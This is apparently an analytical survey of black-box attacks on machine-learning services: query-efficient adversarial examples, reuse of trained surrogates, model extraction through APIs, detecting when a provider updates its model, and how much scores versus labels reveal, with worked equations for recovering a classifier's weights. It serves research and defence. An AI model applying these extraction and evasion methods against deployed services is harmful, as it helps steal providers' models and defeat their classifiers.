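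Suppose a change to the image lowers the target's probability for "cat" from 0.80 to 0.72, so its logarithm falls by 0.105. If the surrogate's slopes predict a fall of only 0.020 and γ is 1, the backward loss is 0.085², or about 0.007. Training then makes the surrogate steeper in that direction. If the surrogate gave "cat" a probability of 0.90 for the original image, the forward loss is 0.10², or 0.01, and training also lowers that probability towards 0.80.

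Both losses helped during the attack. Against the Inception-V3 network, SimBA++ needed 295.7 queries on average. Training on the forward loss alone reduced this to 276.8, the backward loss alone to 257.8, and both together to 243.8.

To test reuse, Yang and colleagues ran LeBA on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, froze the surrogate, and used it to attack another 1,000. For comparison, they ran SimBA++ on the new photographs. The two attacks differed only in the local model's weights, so this is a cleaner test than the query counts in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. The table gives the mean number of queries per successful attack. Its last column shows how much the frozen surrogate reduced that number on the photographs it had trained on.

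| Target | Public model, new photographs | Trained surrogate, new photographs | Reduction, new photographs | Reduction, old photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 183.0 | 151.3 | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 110.4 | 97.2 | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 2.4% | 16.6% |
| Inception-V4 | 245.1 | 215.9 | 11.9% | 23.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 325.8 | 290.8 | 10.7% | 8.1% |

The surrogate reduced the number of queries needed for all five targets, but by very different amounts. For VGG-16, it saved a sixth of the queries on old photographs and almost none on new ones, so most of what it had learned seems to have been specific to the images it trained on. For ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet-V2, the savings were as large on new photographs as on old ones.

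Some of these differences may be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues repeated their attacks on the first set of photographs, the mean number of queries for a given target and method often varied by ten or more. Only the gain against Inception-V3 is clearly larger than the variation between these runs, although all five results are in the same direction, which is reassuring.

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) reran LeBA independently in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*. They trained it on 1,000 photographs and tested it on 2,000 others, and reported medians because a few very hard images can dominate a mean. The median fell from 30 queries with SimBA++ to 8 with LeBA for VGG-16, and from 59 to 27 for Inception-V3. (LeBA's code crashed on ResNet-50.) Training the surrogate may help a lot with typical images and much less with the hardest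 ones, which would explain why the original study's mean for VGG-16 barely changed. But the two studies used different photographs and different copies of the targets, so this is only a guess.

The same paper also reports that an attacker could do even better without training the local model. Its attack, GFCS, repeatedly changes the image along the gradient of an untuned ResNet-152, and tries random combinations of the model's gradients only when that stops working. GFCS needed a median of 6 queries against VGG-16 and 18 against Inception-V3, although it failed slightly more often than LeBA on Inception-V3. Using a public model better can evidently save as many queries as training it on the target's outputs.

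### Does the first set pay for itself?

The savings on new images are not the whole account, because the attacker also spent queries on the first set. Let C₁ be the number of queries spent on the first set while training the surrogate, C₀ the number the same attacks would have taken with a fixed local model, d the number of queries saved per new image, and m the number of new images. If the attacker queried the first set only to train the surrogate, the net saving is

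m · d − C₁

If the attacker wanted adversarial examples for the first set anyway, those queries were necessary with or without training, and the net saving is

m · d + (C₀ − C₁)

The table applies this to LeBA. It uses the averages that count each failed attack as 10,000 queries, because failed attacks use queries too. The last column shows how many new images the attacker would need before the queries saved equaled the queries used on the first set, assuming the saving per image stayed the same.

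| Target | Spent on first 1,000 (C₁) | Saved on first 1,000 (C₀ − C₁) | Saved on next 1,000 | New images needed to repay C₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 302,300 | 71,000 | 41,500 | about 7,300 |
| ResNet-50 | 188,500 | 8,600 | 13,200 | about 14,300 |
| VGG-16 | 155,400 | 20,400 | 2,400 | about 64,800 |
| Inception-V4 | 472,900 | 110,200 | 38,700 | about 12,200 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 836,700 | 115,100 | 34,200 | about 24,500 |

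An attacker who queried 1,000 photographs of no interest just to prepare for another 1,000 would use far more queries than the preparation saved, whichever model was the target. Against Inception-V3, the net loss would be about 261,000 queries. But an attacker who wanted to attack all 2,000 photographs would save 112,500 queries, or 19% of the total. Most of that saving comes from the first set, because the surrogate already reduced the number of queries needed while it was being trained.

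The same reasoning applies to *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, where the training data came from attacks the researchers wanted to make anyway. On MNIST, tuning took computing time but no extra queries. On the normal CIFAR-10 target, d was negative, so more images would only have increased the loss.

An attacker who wants a copy of the target nearly always needs the answers to the first query set as training data, whether or not the early surrogate is useful. Reusing that surrogate is therefore worthwhile if it improves the copy at all for the same number of queries, as long as it takes little extra computing.

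### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing their results cannot show which difference was responsible.

| | *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, normal CIFAR-10 target | LeBA |
|---|---|---|
| What the surrogate learns from | Labels | Probabilities, and how they change |
| Data in each round of training | Up to 50,000 images, mostly leftovers from many searches | 24 small changes from one search |
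| Starting model | Three small networks | A large public network |
| Attacker's goal | One chosen wrong answer | Any wrong answer |

Lack of variety is unlikely to explain the disagreement by itself. LeBA's training data are, if anything, more repetitive, since each batch comes from a single photograph and many of its images differ only around one pixel. Whether the surrogate learns from labels or scores may matter more. A network learns little from a hundred nearly identical images with the same label, and may become too confident about similar images. But the differences between their scores show how the target's output changes with small changes to the input, which an attacker needs to know to make adversarial examples.

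LeBA's backward loss saved about twice as many queries as its forward loss, which gives this idea some support. But this comparison covers only one target, on the photographs used for training. It doesn't include a version trained on labels, so nobody has shown that LeBA would fail with the kind of training that failed on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues tested different starting models. Training reduced the mean number of queries against Inception-V3 by 15% to 20% when the local model was one of three ResNets of different sizes. When it was VGG-16, the mean rose slightly, from 336.6 to 337.8, though it fell by 8% when they counted failures. They conclude that the method is not sensitive to the choice, but the VGG-16 result suggests that the starting model matters somewhat. They also tried leaving the public model fixed and training a second network to correct its slopes. This reduced the mean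 by only 9 queries, compared with 52 for training the public model itself.

The starting transfer rate explains little, since it was about the same on MNIST (60.6%) as on CIFAR-10 (65.6%). The type of search seems to matter. On CIFAR-10, leftovers from AutoZOOM did much more damage than those from NES, though it is unclear why.

*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a later attack similar to the remedies that Suya and colleagues proposed. It trains the surrogate on the target's scores for both ordinary images and adversarial examples, changing only the last three layers. A separate generator network uses the surrogate to propose a starting point for each search. On CIFAR-10, adding this system to an existing attack called Square reduced the mean number of queries against one target from 227.3 to 39.7.

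That is a much bigger gain than LeBA's, but it comes from comparing the whole system with an attack that has no local model. Much of the gain may come from the generator, which was trained using a public model before the attack. In a separate test on ImageNet, where the attacker used none of the target's outputs, the generator alone raised the success rate of a simple transfer attack on ResNet-18 from 35.5% to 56.8%. The results for Square therefore show that training on mixed images can be part of a successful attack on CIFAR-10, but not that it fixed the problem Suya and colleagues found.

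Little work seems to have followed the early tests from 2019 and 2020, and no newer experiment appears to repeat them on current models. *SoK* (2023), a taxonomy of attacks on models that the attacker can only query, lists just three works that use queries to refine a surrogate. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) mentions training a surrogate on answers already collected, but only as an idea for future work. Other attacks, such as the DifAttack method described in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), learn from local models in advance and then adapt to the target. They reuse general knowledge about image models rather than what a particular target revealed in earlier attacks.

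### What a test of extraction would need

Neither experiment compared the reused surrogate with a fresh one trained on all the stored answers. The public model that LeBA outperformed was not trained on any of those answers. An extraction experiment needs to compare the reused and fresh surrogates on fidelity.

Suppose an attacker has an old query set and the surrogate trained on it, and can now make a fixed number of new queries. The experiment would compare these seven versions:

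| Version | How the attacker chooses new inputs | Starting weights | Answers used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New only | At random | Fresh | New |
| Weights only | At random | Old surrogate's | New |
| Pooled | At random | Fresh | Old and new |
| Warm start | At random | Old surrogate's | Old and new |
| Guided | With the old surrogate | Fresh | Old and new |
| Guided by a public model | With a model that never saw the target's answers | Fresh | Old and new |
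| Guided warm start | With the old surrogate | Old surrogate's | Old and new |

The pooled version is the main control. If the warm start beats it, the old weights help more than the answers used to train them would on their own. If the guided version beats it, using the old surrogate to select queries works better than selecting them at random. To show that this benefit comes from what the attacker learned about the target, a guided attack must also beat one guided by a public model. Otherwise, the benefit comes from having any reasonable image model, as GFCS suggests it sometimes does.

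The comparison between "weights only" and "new only" applies to an attacker who no longer has the old answers. The last version would show whether guidance and a warm start work well together, since a warm start could reduce the benefit of better queries.

Existing extraction research covers parts of this design. Pal and colleagues compared selection rules with random selection, which is close to comparing guided with pooled, and found mostly small gains. Moshruba and Parsa measure fidelity, but their attack grows a single query set until the budget runs out, so it has no separate old and new sets to compare. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for copying language models, gives six attacks the same query budget and a shared pool of queries, then tests the surrogates under the same conditions on held-out inputs. It trains a fresh surrogate for every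 configuration. Adding versions that start from an earlier surrogate would make it a test of reuse.

The result could depend on how the surrogates are trained. All the fresh surrogates should start from the same kind of weights, whether random or from a public model. Every version should be trained until it stops improving, because otherwise a warm start might do better only because it had more training in total. Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds.

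The researchers should keep the test inputs out of both query sets. They should also vary how much the new inputs resemble the old ones, since LeBA's results for VGG-16 show that very little of what a surrogate learns about one set of images may apply to the next, even when it has learned a lot. They should run the experiment once with only labels and once with full scores, because LeBA needs scores to compute its losses.

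The results would be easiest to use if they were expressed as the number of queries needed to reach a given fidelity. If the pooled surrogate reached 80% fidelity after 10,000 queries and the guided one after 8,500, reuse would have saved 1,500 queries, or 15%. A provider could compare that saving with its price per query or daily query cap.

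## When do earlier queries stop being useful?

A stored query set holds the target's answers to particular inputs at a particular time, and an earlier surrogate often helped choose those inputs. The set may become less useful if the attacker changes the surrogate's architecture, the next inputs come from a different distribution, or the provider changes the target.

### Changing the surrogate's architecture

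An attacker who switches to a different kind of network usually can't load the old weights into it, so only the stored answers carry over. If the attacker picked the old inputs at random, the switch should do little harm, because no surrogate influenced the choice. Liang, Li and Pang (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, sent random queries to commercial services that recognise emotions in faces and trained ResNets of four sizes on the answers. Across the four sizes, fidelity varied by less than 0.6 points against Amazon's service and less than 0.2 against Face++.

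Active learning selects queries using a particular surrogate, and inputs on which that model is uncertain may be of little use for training another. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested this on four collections of short texts. They started with a random 2.5% of each pool and used one model to select more texts in rounds. They then trained a second model on the resulting set and compared it with the same model trained on a random set of equal size. People labeled the texts, so the results measure accuracy on a task and do not directly measure fidelity to a target.

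The models were a support vector machine (SVM), which is an older and simpler kind of classifier; a convolutional network (CNN); and an LSTM, which processes a text word by word. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the two neural networks when the training set was 20% of the pool and the rule was to pick the most uncertain texts. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

| Final model | Texts | Random | Chosen by SVM | Chosen by CNN | Chosen by LSTM |
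|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Film reviews | 69.4 | 69.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| CNN | Objective or subjective | 87.9 | 87.6 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| CNN | Types of question | 76.1 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| CNN | Product reviews | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.8 | 71.5 |
| LSTM | Film reviews | 67.2 | 65.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| LSTM | Objective or subjective | 86.7 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| LSTM | Types of question | 71.5 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
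| LSTM | Product reviews | 68.0 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 66.3 |

Across all three models, three selection rules and two set sizes, a training set chosen by a different model beat a random one in only 37.5% of cases. When the model chose its own training set, the figure was 60.9%. Changing the model therefore made active learning less reliable, but it wasn't very reliable even without the change. On product reviews, for example, the LSTM did worse with its own selection than with a random one.

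Results were better for a second task, finding names of people, places and organisations in text. For this task, sets chosen by a different model never did worse than randomly chosen ones, and most of the benefit usually carried over. Lowell and colleagues could not predict which tasks would behave this way.

A set of earlier queries that does worse than a random set is still worth keeping, because the attacker has already made those queries. The comparison only shows that random queries would have been a better use of the budget. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) points out that researchers can retrain a poor model but can't recover a labelling budget once they have used it, and the same is true of a query budget.

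### Why no selection suits every surrogate

Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, argue that some loss of this kind is unavoidable because no selection can be reusable for every classifier. They call a selection reusable if a different classifier learns at least as much from it, on average, as from a random sample of the same size. With a fixed number of queries, active learning can take more inputs from some regions only by taking fewer from others, and it takes fewer from regions that make no difference to the classifier doing the selecting. But for any such region, some other classifier could use the missing detail, and that classifier may learn more from a random sample.

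An example adapted from theirs shows how this could affect an attacker. Suppose each input is a single number, and the target's answer changes three times as the number rises. The old surrogate can place only one boundary, and its best position, in the middle, gives 98% fidelity. Answers from the two small outer regions can't improve on that. The attacker looks at 1,000 candidate inputs and is four times as likely to query one from a large region as one from a small region.

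| Region | Target's answer | Candidates | Chance of querying each | Expected queries | Weight | Expected queries × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | A | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Left | B | 490 | 0.20 | 98 | 5 | 490 |
| Right | A | 490 | 0.20 | 98 | 5 | 490 |
| Far right | B | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |

The attacker then switches to a surrogate that can place three boundaries. This surrogate could reach 100% fidelity, but only if the query set includes answers from both outer regions. Each missing region lowers fidelity by one percentage point. The chance that the set has no answers from a given outer region is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. It would have been about 11% if the attacker had chosen all 197 queries at random.

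Van Tulder and Loog ran a similar experiment, in which a linear classifier selected the data and a more flexible one trained on it. The flexible classifier did worse than it did with randomly selected data, especially when the sample was small. In larger samples, even neglected regions contain some examples, and better coverage elsewhere can make up for the missing ones.

They also looked for conditions that would guarantee reusability. The old classifier would have to be able to represent every solution available to the new one, and the new one would have to be able to represent the old one's best solution. Moving to a more flexible surrogate, a natural reason to change architecture, breaks the first condition. Reuse can still work without the guarantee. On a handwriting dataset, one of their more flexible classifiers did better with data selected by a linear classifier than with random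 data.

*Importance weighting* is a partial remedy, and the last two columns of the table show how it works. The attacker decides at random whether to query each candidate x and records the probability s(x) of querying it. In training, the attacker multiplies the error on each queried input by 1/s(x). Inputs from the outer regions are a quarter as likely to enter the set, so they count four times as much. On average, the weighted set therefore has the same proportions as the original candidates.

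The weights restore proportions, but they can't supply detail where the attacker made few or no queries. If the attacker queried nothing in the far-left region, there is no answer to weight. A single answer there counts as much as 20 candidates, so an unusual one can distort the surrogate. Van Tulder and Loog built a dataset with scattered outliers to show this. With 500 candidates, a classifier trained on the weighted selection had an error rate of 4.2%, compared with 2.8% for one trained on random data. They found it hard to produce this effect on purpose, but removing the weights also improved the results on several real datasets and worsened them on others.

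Most extraction attacks couldn't use these weights. The rules that Pal and colleagues tested always take the inputs with the highest scores, so the other inputs have no chance of being selected, and 1/s(x) is undefined for them. To use the weights, an attacker would have to add some randomness to the selection from the start. Van Tulder and Loog tested only fairly simple classifiers, so it is unclear how much weighting would help a deep surrogate.

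### Moving to a different kind of input

A surrogate may do poorly on inputs unlike its training data, even with the same architecture and target. Liang and colleagues queried commercial services with one dataset and measured fidelity on another. The table shows their results for Face++, in percent. KDEF contains posed photographs of people with exaggerated expressions, while the other three datasets contain more ordinary pictures.

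| Dataset used for queries | Tested on KDEF | Tested on RAFDB | Tested on EXPW | Tested on FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | 73.61 | 37.67 | 47.79 | 40.78 |
| RAFDB | 63.72 | 66.76 | 56.91 | 56.06 |
| EXPW | 67.01 | 66.02 | 68.40 | 66.39 |
| FER+ | 50.00 | 57.15 | 58.91 | 64.29 |

The surrogate trained on EXPW did about equally well on all four datasets. On FER+, it beat the surrogate trained on FER+ itself, though it had about 27,000 answers to learn from instead of 3,000. KDEF and FER+ are similar in size, so the sharp fall for KDEF probably comes from its unusual photographs. An attacker who expects to need other kinds of input later should therefore prefer a large, varied query set.

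The loss of fidelity also depends on the target service. A surrogate trained on Amazon's answers to Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops had 68.05% fidelity on film reviews, compared with 84.30% for one trained on its answers to film reviews. For Microsoft's service, the same change in training data reduced fidelity only from 86.35% to 84.60%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger for Amazon because its service has an extra class for mixed opinions.

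*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks on GraphCLIP, a newer kind of target that works on graphs, such as research papers linked by citations. GraphCLIP turns each item and its neighbours into an embedding, then assigns the item to the class whose description has the most similar embedding. The attacker receives the embeddings, which contain far more detail than a label.

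One attack queried GraphCLIP with GraphCLIP's own training graphs, and another used three other public graphs. Both sets of surrogates were tested on the same seven new graphs. The table gives the average fidelity over all seven and the fidelity on Instagram, the only social network among them.

| Surrogate | Target's training graphs, average | Other graphs, average | Target's training graphs, Instagram | Other graphs, Instagram |
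|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 85.8% | 82.8% | 93.8% | 86.3% |
| GAT | 83.0% | 78.6% | 83.0% | 68.6% |
| GCN | 80.2% | 67.8% | 81.3% | 48.6% |

The GPS surrogate, which uses the same type of layer as the target, lost three points on average, while the much simpler GCN lost twelve. All three surrogates lost more on Instagram, probably because the other public graphs covered only shopping and academic papers. The target's training graphs were also about ten times as large in total, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

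Queries were more useful when they resembled the test data than when they resembled the target's training data. PubMed, a graph of medical papers, was part of GraphCLIP's training data, but the GAT surrogate trained on 1,000 PubMed queries averaged 64.26% fidelity on three other academic graphs. With 100 queries from a large graph of arXiv papers, it averaged 73.16%.

Another result from Xu and colleagues suggests that a poorly matched old query set may add little. The GAT surrogate reached 78.56% with 250 queries from the large arXiv graph, and 78.28% with 300 from that graph, 300 from a smaller arXiv graph and 400 from PubMed. The 750 extra queries, 700 of them from the other two graphs, brought no visible gain. But the number of passes through the data also differed, and Xu and colleagues did not set out to test reuse.

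### When the provider changes the target

Companies update the models behind their APIs, often without telling customers how. In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same inputs to commercial image, speech and text services between 2020 and 2022, and collected about 1.76 million answers. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset.

Their measure of *prediction overlap* is the most useful one for an attacker. It is the share of inputs that receive the same label at both times:

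PO(t₁, t₂) = (number of inputs x with f(x, t₁) = f(x, t₂)) / (total number of inputs)

Here f(x, t) is the target's label for x at time t. The first row below comes from Chen and colleagues, and the others come from Liang and colleagues, who analysed the same collection.

| Service | Inputs | Period | Prediction overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Spoken digits | 2020 to 2021 | 79.4% |
| Amazon | Film reviews | 2020 to 2021 | 83.2% |
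| Amazon | Film reviews | 2021 to 2022 | 99.4% |
| Google | Faces (EXPW) | 2020 to 2021 | 90.8% |
| Microsoft | Faces (FER+) | 2020 to 2021 | 96.1% |
| Microsoft | Faces (RAFDB) | 2020 to 2021 | 99.8% |

Age alone is a poor guide to whether a query set is out of date, because a service can change at very different rates from year to year. Amazon's service changed about a sixth of its answers in one year and almost none in the next. Published accuracy is also a poor guide, since an update can introduce new mistakes while correcting old ones. This apparently happened at IBM, where accuracy rose by only 4% while 20.6% of the answers changed.

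More detailed answers may go out of date sooner, because confidence scores can change even when labels don't. Between 2020 and 2021, the average confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose by 31.7% on inputs whose labels stayed the same. This wouldn't affect a surrogate trained on hard labels, but one trained on the earlier scores would learn values that the target no longer gives.

The overlap (PO) between the old and new targets' answers limits how much an old surrogate's fidelity can change. If its fidelity to the old target was F, its fidelity to the new one on the same inputs must lie between F − (1 − PO) and F + (1 − PO). It falls to the lower bound if the surrogate had matched every answer that changed, and rises to the upper bound if every changed answer now matches the surrogate. With F = 80% and Amazon's overlap of 83.2%, the new fidelity could be anywhere from 63.2% to 96.8%.

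Nobody seems to have measured where in that range a real surrogate would fall. Liang and colleagues trained a new surrogate on each year's answers and tested it against the same year's target. For Amazon's service, the new surrogate's fidelity was only 2.43 points lower after the large update, so the new version was about as easy to copy as the old one. An attacker can't infer from this how well the 2020 surrogate would match the 2021 target.

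*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 language model endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) for more than four months. It reports 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints (15%), with 34 of the changes affecting models with publicly available weights. The checks can detect small shifts in probability, so some of the changes may have had little effect on the text users received.

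### Testing old answers by asking again

An attacker can check whether the target's answers have changed by resending a random sample of old queries. If the target always gives the same answer to the same input, any different answer means the target has changed. If an update has changed 1% of the answers, resending 200 queries has an 87% chance of revealing it. If all 200 answers match, the attacker can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the stored answers have changed. For an original set of 10,000 queries, this check increases the number of queries by 2%.

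Random variation makes the test harder to interpret. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can receive different answers from an unchanged model. Let pⱼ be the probability that the old target gives answer j to a particular query, and qⱼ the probability that the current target gives it. The chance that two separate answers differ is then

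- 1 − Σ pⱼ² if both come from the old target,
- 1 − Σ qⱼ² if both come from the current target, and
- 1 − Σ pⱼqⱼ if one comes from each.

Suppose the old target answered a query "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%. Two answers to that query would differ 18% of the time, so an attacker who expected perfect agreement would wrongly conclude that the target had changed.

The rate at which old and current answers differ should be compared with a baseline that averages two rates: how often two old answers differ, and how often two current answers differ. Using only the current rate can hide a change. Suppose an update changes the probabilities of two answers from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%. Two current answers then differ 42% of the time, while an old and a current answer differ only 34% of the time, so the attacker might conclude that nothing had changed. Two old answers differ 18% of the time,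 which makes the correct baseline 30%. The excess of 4 points equals ½ Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)², where pⱼ and qⱼ are the old and current probabilities of answer j. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. To calculate it, the attacker needs to have asked some of the original queries twice before the update.

Auditors who check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises face a similar problem. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares an API's answers with those of a reference copy the auditor can run freely. An attacker rarely has a copy of the old target, so it has to compare new answers with the ones it stored. The paper also considers a provider that sends only some queries to a different model, which would make a real change look more like ordinary variation.

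The choice of queries to repeat also affects the result. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a recent method that uses "border inputs", prompts for which several tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the output. A small change to the model can alter which token is most likely, so these prompts are good for detecting a change but bad for estimating how many ordinary answers it affects. A query set built by active learning probably has the same bias, since uncertainty rules favour inputs near the surrogate's decision boundary, and many of these will also lie near the target's. Repeating a sample from such a set would tend to exaggerate how much the target has changed on ordinary inputs. An attacker who also stored some randomly chosen queries could repeat those to make the estimate.

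## How much does each level of output detail give away in a classifier?

An exact score can replace up to a hundred labels for an attacker, or no more than one, depending on the target model. The number is near a hundred for simple models such as logistic regression, because exact scores let an attacker calculate the model's parameters instead of training a copy.

### Solving for the weights

A logistic regression with two classes multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the results and an intercept b, and turns the total into a probability p for class 1:

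p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Rearranging this gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker knows x and p, so each exact score gives one linear equation in the d weights and the intercept. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, d + 1 queries are then enough to find the weights and the intercept. The equations must be independent, which they almost always are if the attacker chooses the queries at random.

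Suppose the target takes two inputs and has weights w = (2, −1) and intercept b = 0.5. The attacker sends three queries, and the API returns exact scores, scores rounded to one decimal place, or labels.

| Query | Exact score | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Rounded score | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622… | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.405 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924… | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.197 | 1 |
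| (0, 1) | 0.378… | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.405 | 0 |

The first query gives b directly, and subtracting b from the other two values gives the weights. The exact scores recover w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. The rounded scores give w = (1.79, −0.81) and b = 0.41. These weights are off by 10% to 20%, but the boundary between the classes hardly moves. If inputs are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, the model recovered from rounded scores disagrees with the original on 1.5% of them.

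More queries would reduce the error further, especially where the score is close to 0.5. A rounded score of 0.6 means that w·x + b lies between 0.20 and 0.62, a narrower range than the 1.73 to 2.94 implied by a rounded score of 0.9.

The three labels reveal much less. They show only that b and w₁ + b are positive and w₂ + b is negative, which is true of infinitely many models. But the attacker can use more queries to locate the boundary. It crosses the segment between (0, 0) and (0, 1), because those points have different labels, and querying the midpoint shows which half contains the crossing. Ten queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining segment, locate the crossing to within 0.001, at (0, 0.5). One more query shows that (−1, 0) has label 0, and another ten locate a second crossing at (−0.25, 0). At both crossings w·x + b is zero, so w₂ = −2b and w₁ = 4b.

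After 24 queries instead of three, the attacker knows the model up to a scale factor. More labels would not reveal the scale, because doubling the weights and the intercept leaves every label the same. The missing scale matters only to an attacker who wants the probabilities, since the fidelity is already close to 100%.

Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. Their label-only attacks produced copies that matched several kinds of target model on more than 99% of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation-solving attacks.

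Returning only the top few scores does not protect a two-class model, because the second score is always one minus the first. It helps when there are more classes. In a logistic regression with c classes, the log of the ratio of any two scores is linear in the weights, so a full set of scores gives c − 1 equations per query, while the top two scores give one. For a model with 64 inputs and 10 classes, an attacker who uses only these equations needs 65 queries with full scores and at least 585 with the top two.

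Decision trees have no such equations, but precise scores still help the attacker. A tree's confidence in an answer depends on the training examples that followed the same path through it, so the score nearly identifies the path. Tramèr and colleagues varied their inputs and used the scores to tell the paths apart. On BigML, they used 1,150 queries to copy a tree for credit decisions and 4,013 to copy one for a survey about steak. Both copies agreed with the target on every input they tested. Coarse rounding should weaken this attack, since more paths would share a score.

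### Scores and labels for deep networks

For deep networks, the value of a score depends on how much the surrogate learns from the probabilities that a label leaves out.

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, measured the difference using Knockoff Nets, an attack published the same year by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz. The attacker sends the target a large batch of public photographs, whatever the target's task, and trains a pretrained network on the answers. The original attack assumes the target returns full scores. Atli and colleagues used 100,000 random ImageNet photographs and pretrained 34-layer ResNets for both the target and the surrogate. The table gives accuracy in percent, not fidelity.

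| Target's task | Classes | Target | Surrogate, full scores | Surrogate, labels | Loss from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | 5 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 54.7 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6 | 71.1 | 53.6 | 17.5 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 0.8 |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2 | 54.8 | 18.0 | 36.8 |
| Everyday objects | 256 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 41.9 | 26.6 |

Atli and colleagues conclude that receiving only labels hurts the attacker more when there are many classes, because more scores are missing. The two largest losses fit this, but the other three don't follow the number of classes. Atli and colleagues call the loss on these three tasks low or zero, which is hard to reconcile with the 17.5-point loss on CIFAR-10.

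The classes that the target assigns to the attacker's photographs may also matter. When Atli and colleagues queried the CIFAR-10 target with full scores, it classified few photographs as "horse" or "deer", and these were the surrogate's weakest classes relative to the target. The surrogate identified 79% of horses, compared with the target's 96%, but 86% of cats, compared with 89%. A class that seldom comes first provides few training examples if the target returns only labels, whereas full scores include a probability for it in every answer. This could explain the poor result on birds, because only 1% of the species names also appear in ImageNet, but it is a conjecture.

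The table is best read one row at a time. In the main experiment, which also used full scores, the surrogates reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and 70.9% on birds, compared with 71.1% and 54.8% in the table. Something other than output granularity evidently changed between the two experiments, and on CIFAR-10 it made about as much difference as the switch from full scores to labels. Atli and colleagues also write that rounding scores or returning only the top few weakens the attack, but they give figures only for labels.

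The choice of query images was one of two other factors that could lower a surrogate's accuracy more than coarse outputs did. When Atli and colleagues queried the other four targets with photographs of retinas, the surrogates' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%. So for traffic signs, unsuitable images lowered accuracy by at least 50 percentage points, while the loss of the scores lowered it by less than one.

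The other was the relation between the two networks. These surrogates also had full scores:

| Target | Target's accuracy | ResNet-34 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers, no pretraining | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, no pretraining | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

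Shared pretraining may matter more than shared architecture, though the experiment can't separate the two. Both surrogates were pretrained, and both did badly against the two small targets, which weren't. Atli and colleagues attribute this to the difference in architecture, but VGG-16 and ResNet-34 also have different architectures, and that mismatch lowered the score by only about five points.

### When scores add almost nothing

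A newer comparison found practically no difference between scores and labels. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, gave an attacker all 50,000 of the target's training images without their labels. They kept the queries and the surrogate's architecture the same and changed only what the target returned. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 81.44% accuracy with full scores and 81.55% with labels. On CIFAR-100, it reached 47.34% with full scores and 47.01% with labels. These gaps are smaller than the variation between runs.

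This appears to be because the targets were extremely confident. For the median test image, the CIFAR-10 target gave its top class a probability above 0.99999, leaving less than a millionth for the other nine classes combined. An API that rounded these scores to four decimal places would return a one and nine zeros for at least half of the images, which gives no more information than a label. The CIFAR-100 target was less extreme, with a median top score of 0.994.

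Ullah and Khojasteh then made the scores less extreme without changing the labels. The API divides the target's logits by a temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities. If the logits for cat, lynx and dog are 12, 6 and 4, the scores are 0.997, 0.002 and 0.000 at T = 1, and 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 at T = 4.

Serving scores at temperature T = 4 raised the surrogate's accuracy by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 1 point, and higher temperatures lowered it further. Detailed scores therefore help the attacker only if the probabilities of the classes the classifier did not choose contain useful information. A provider that softens its scores to make them look more reasonable may be helping people copy its model.

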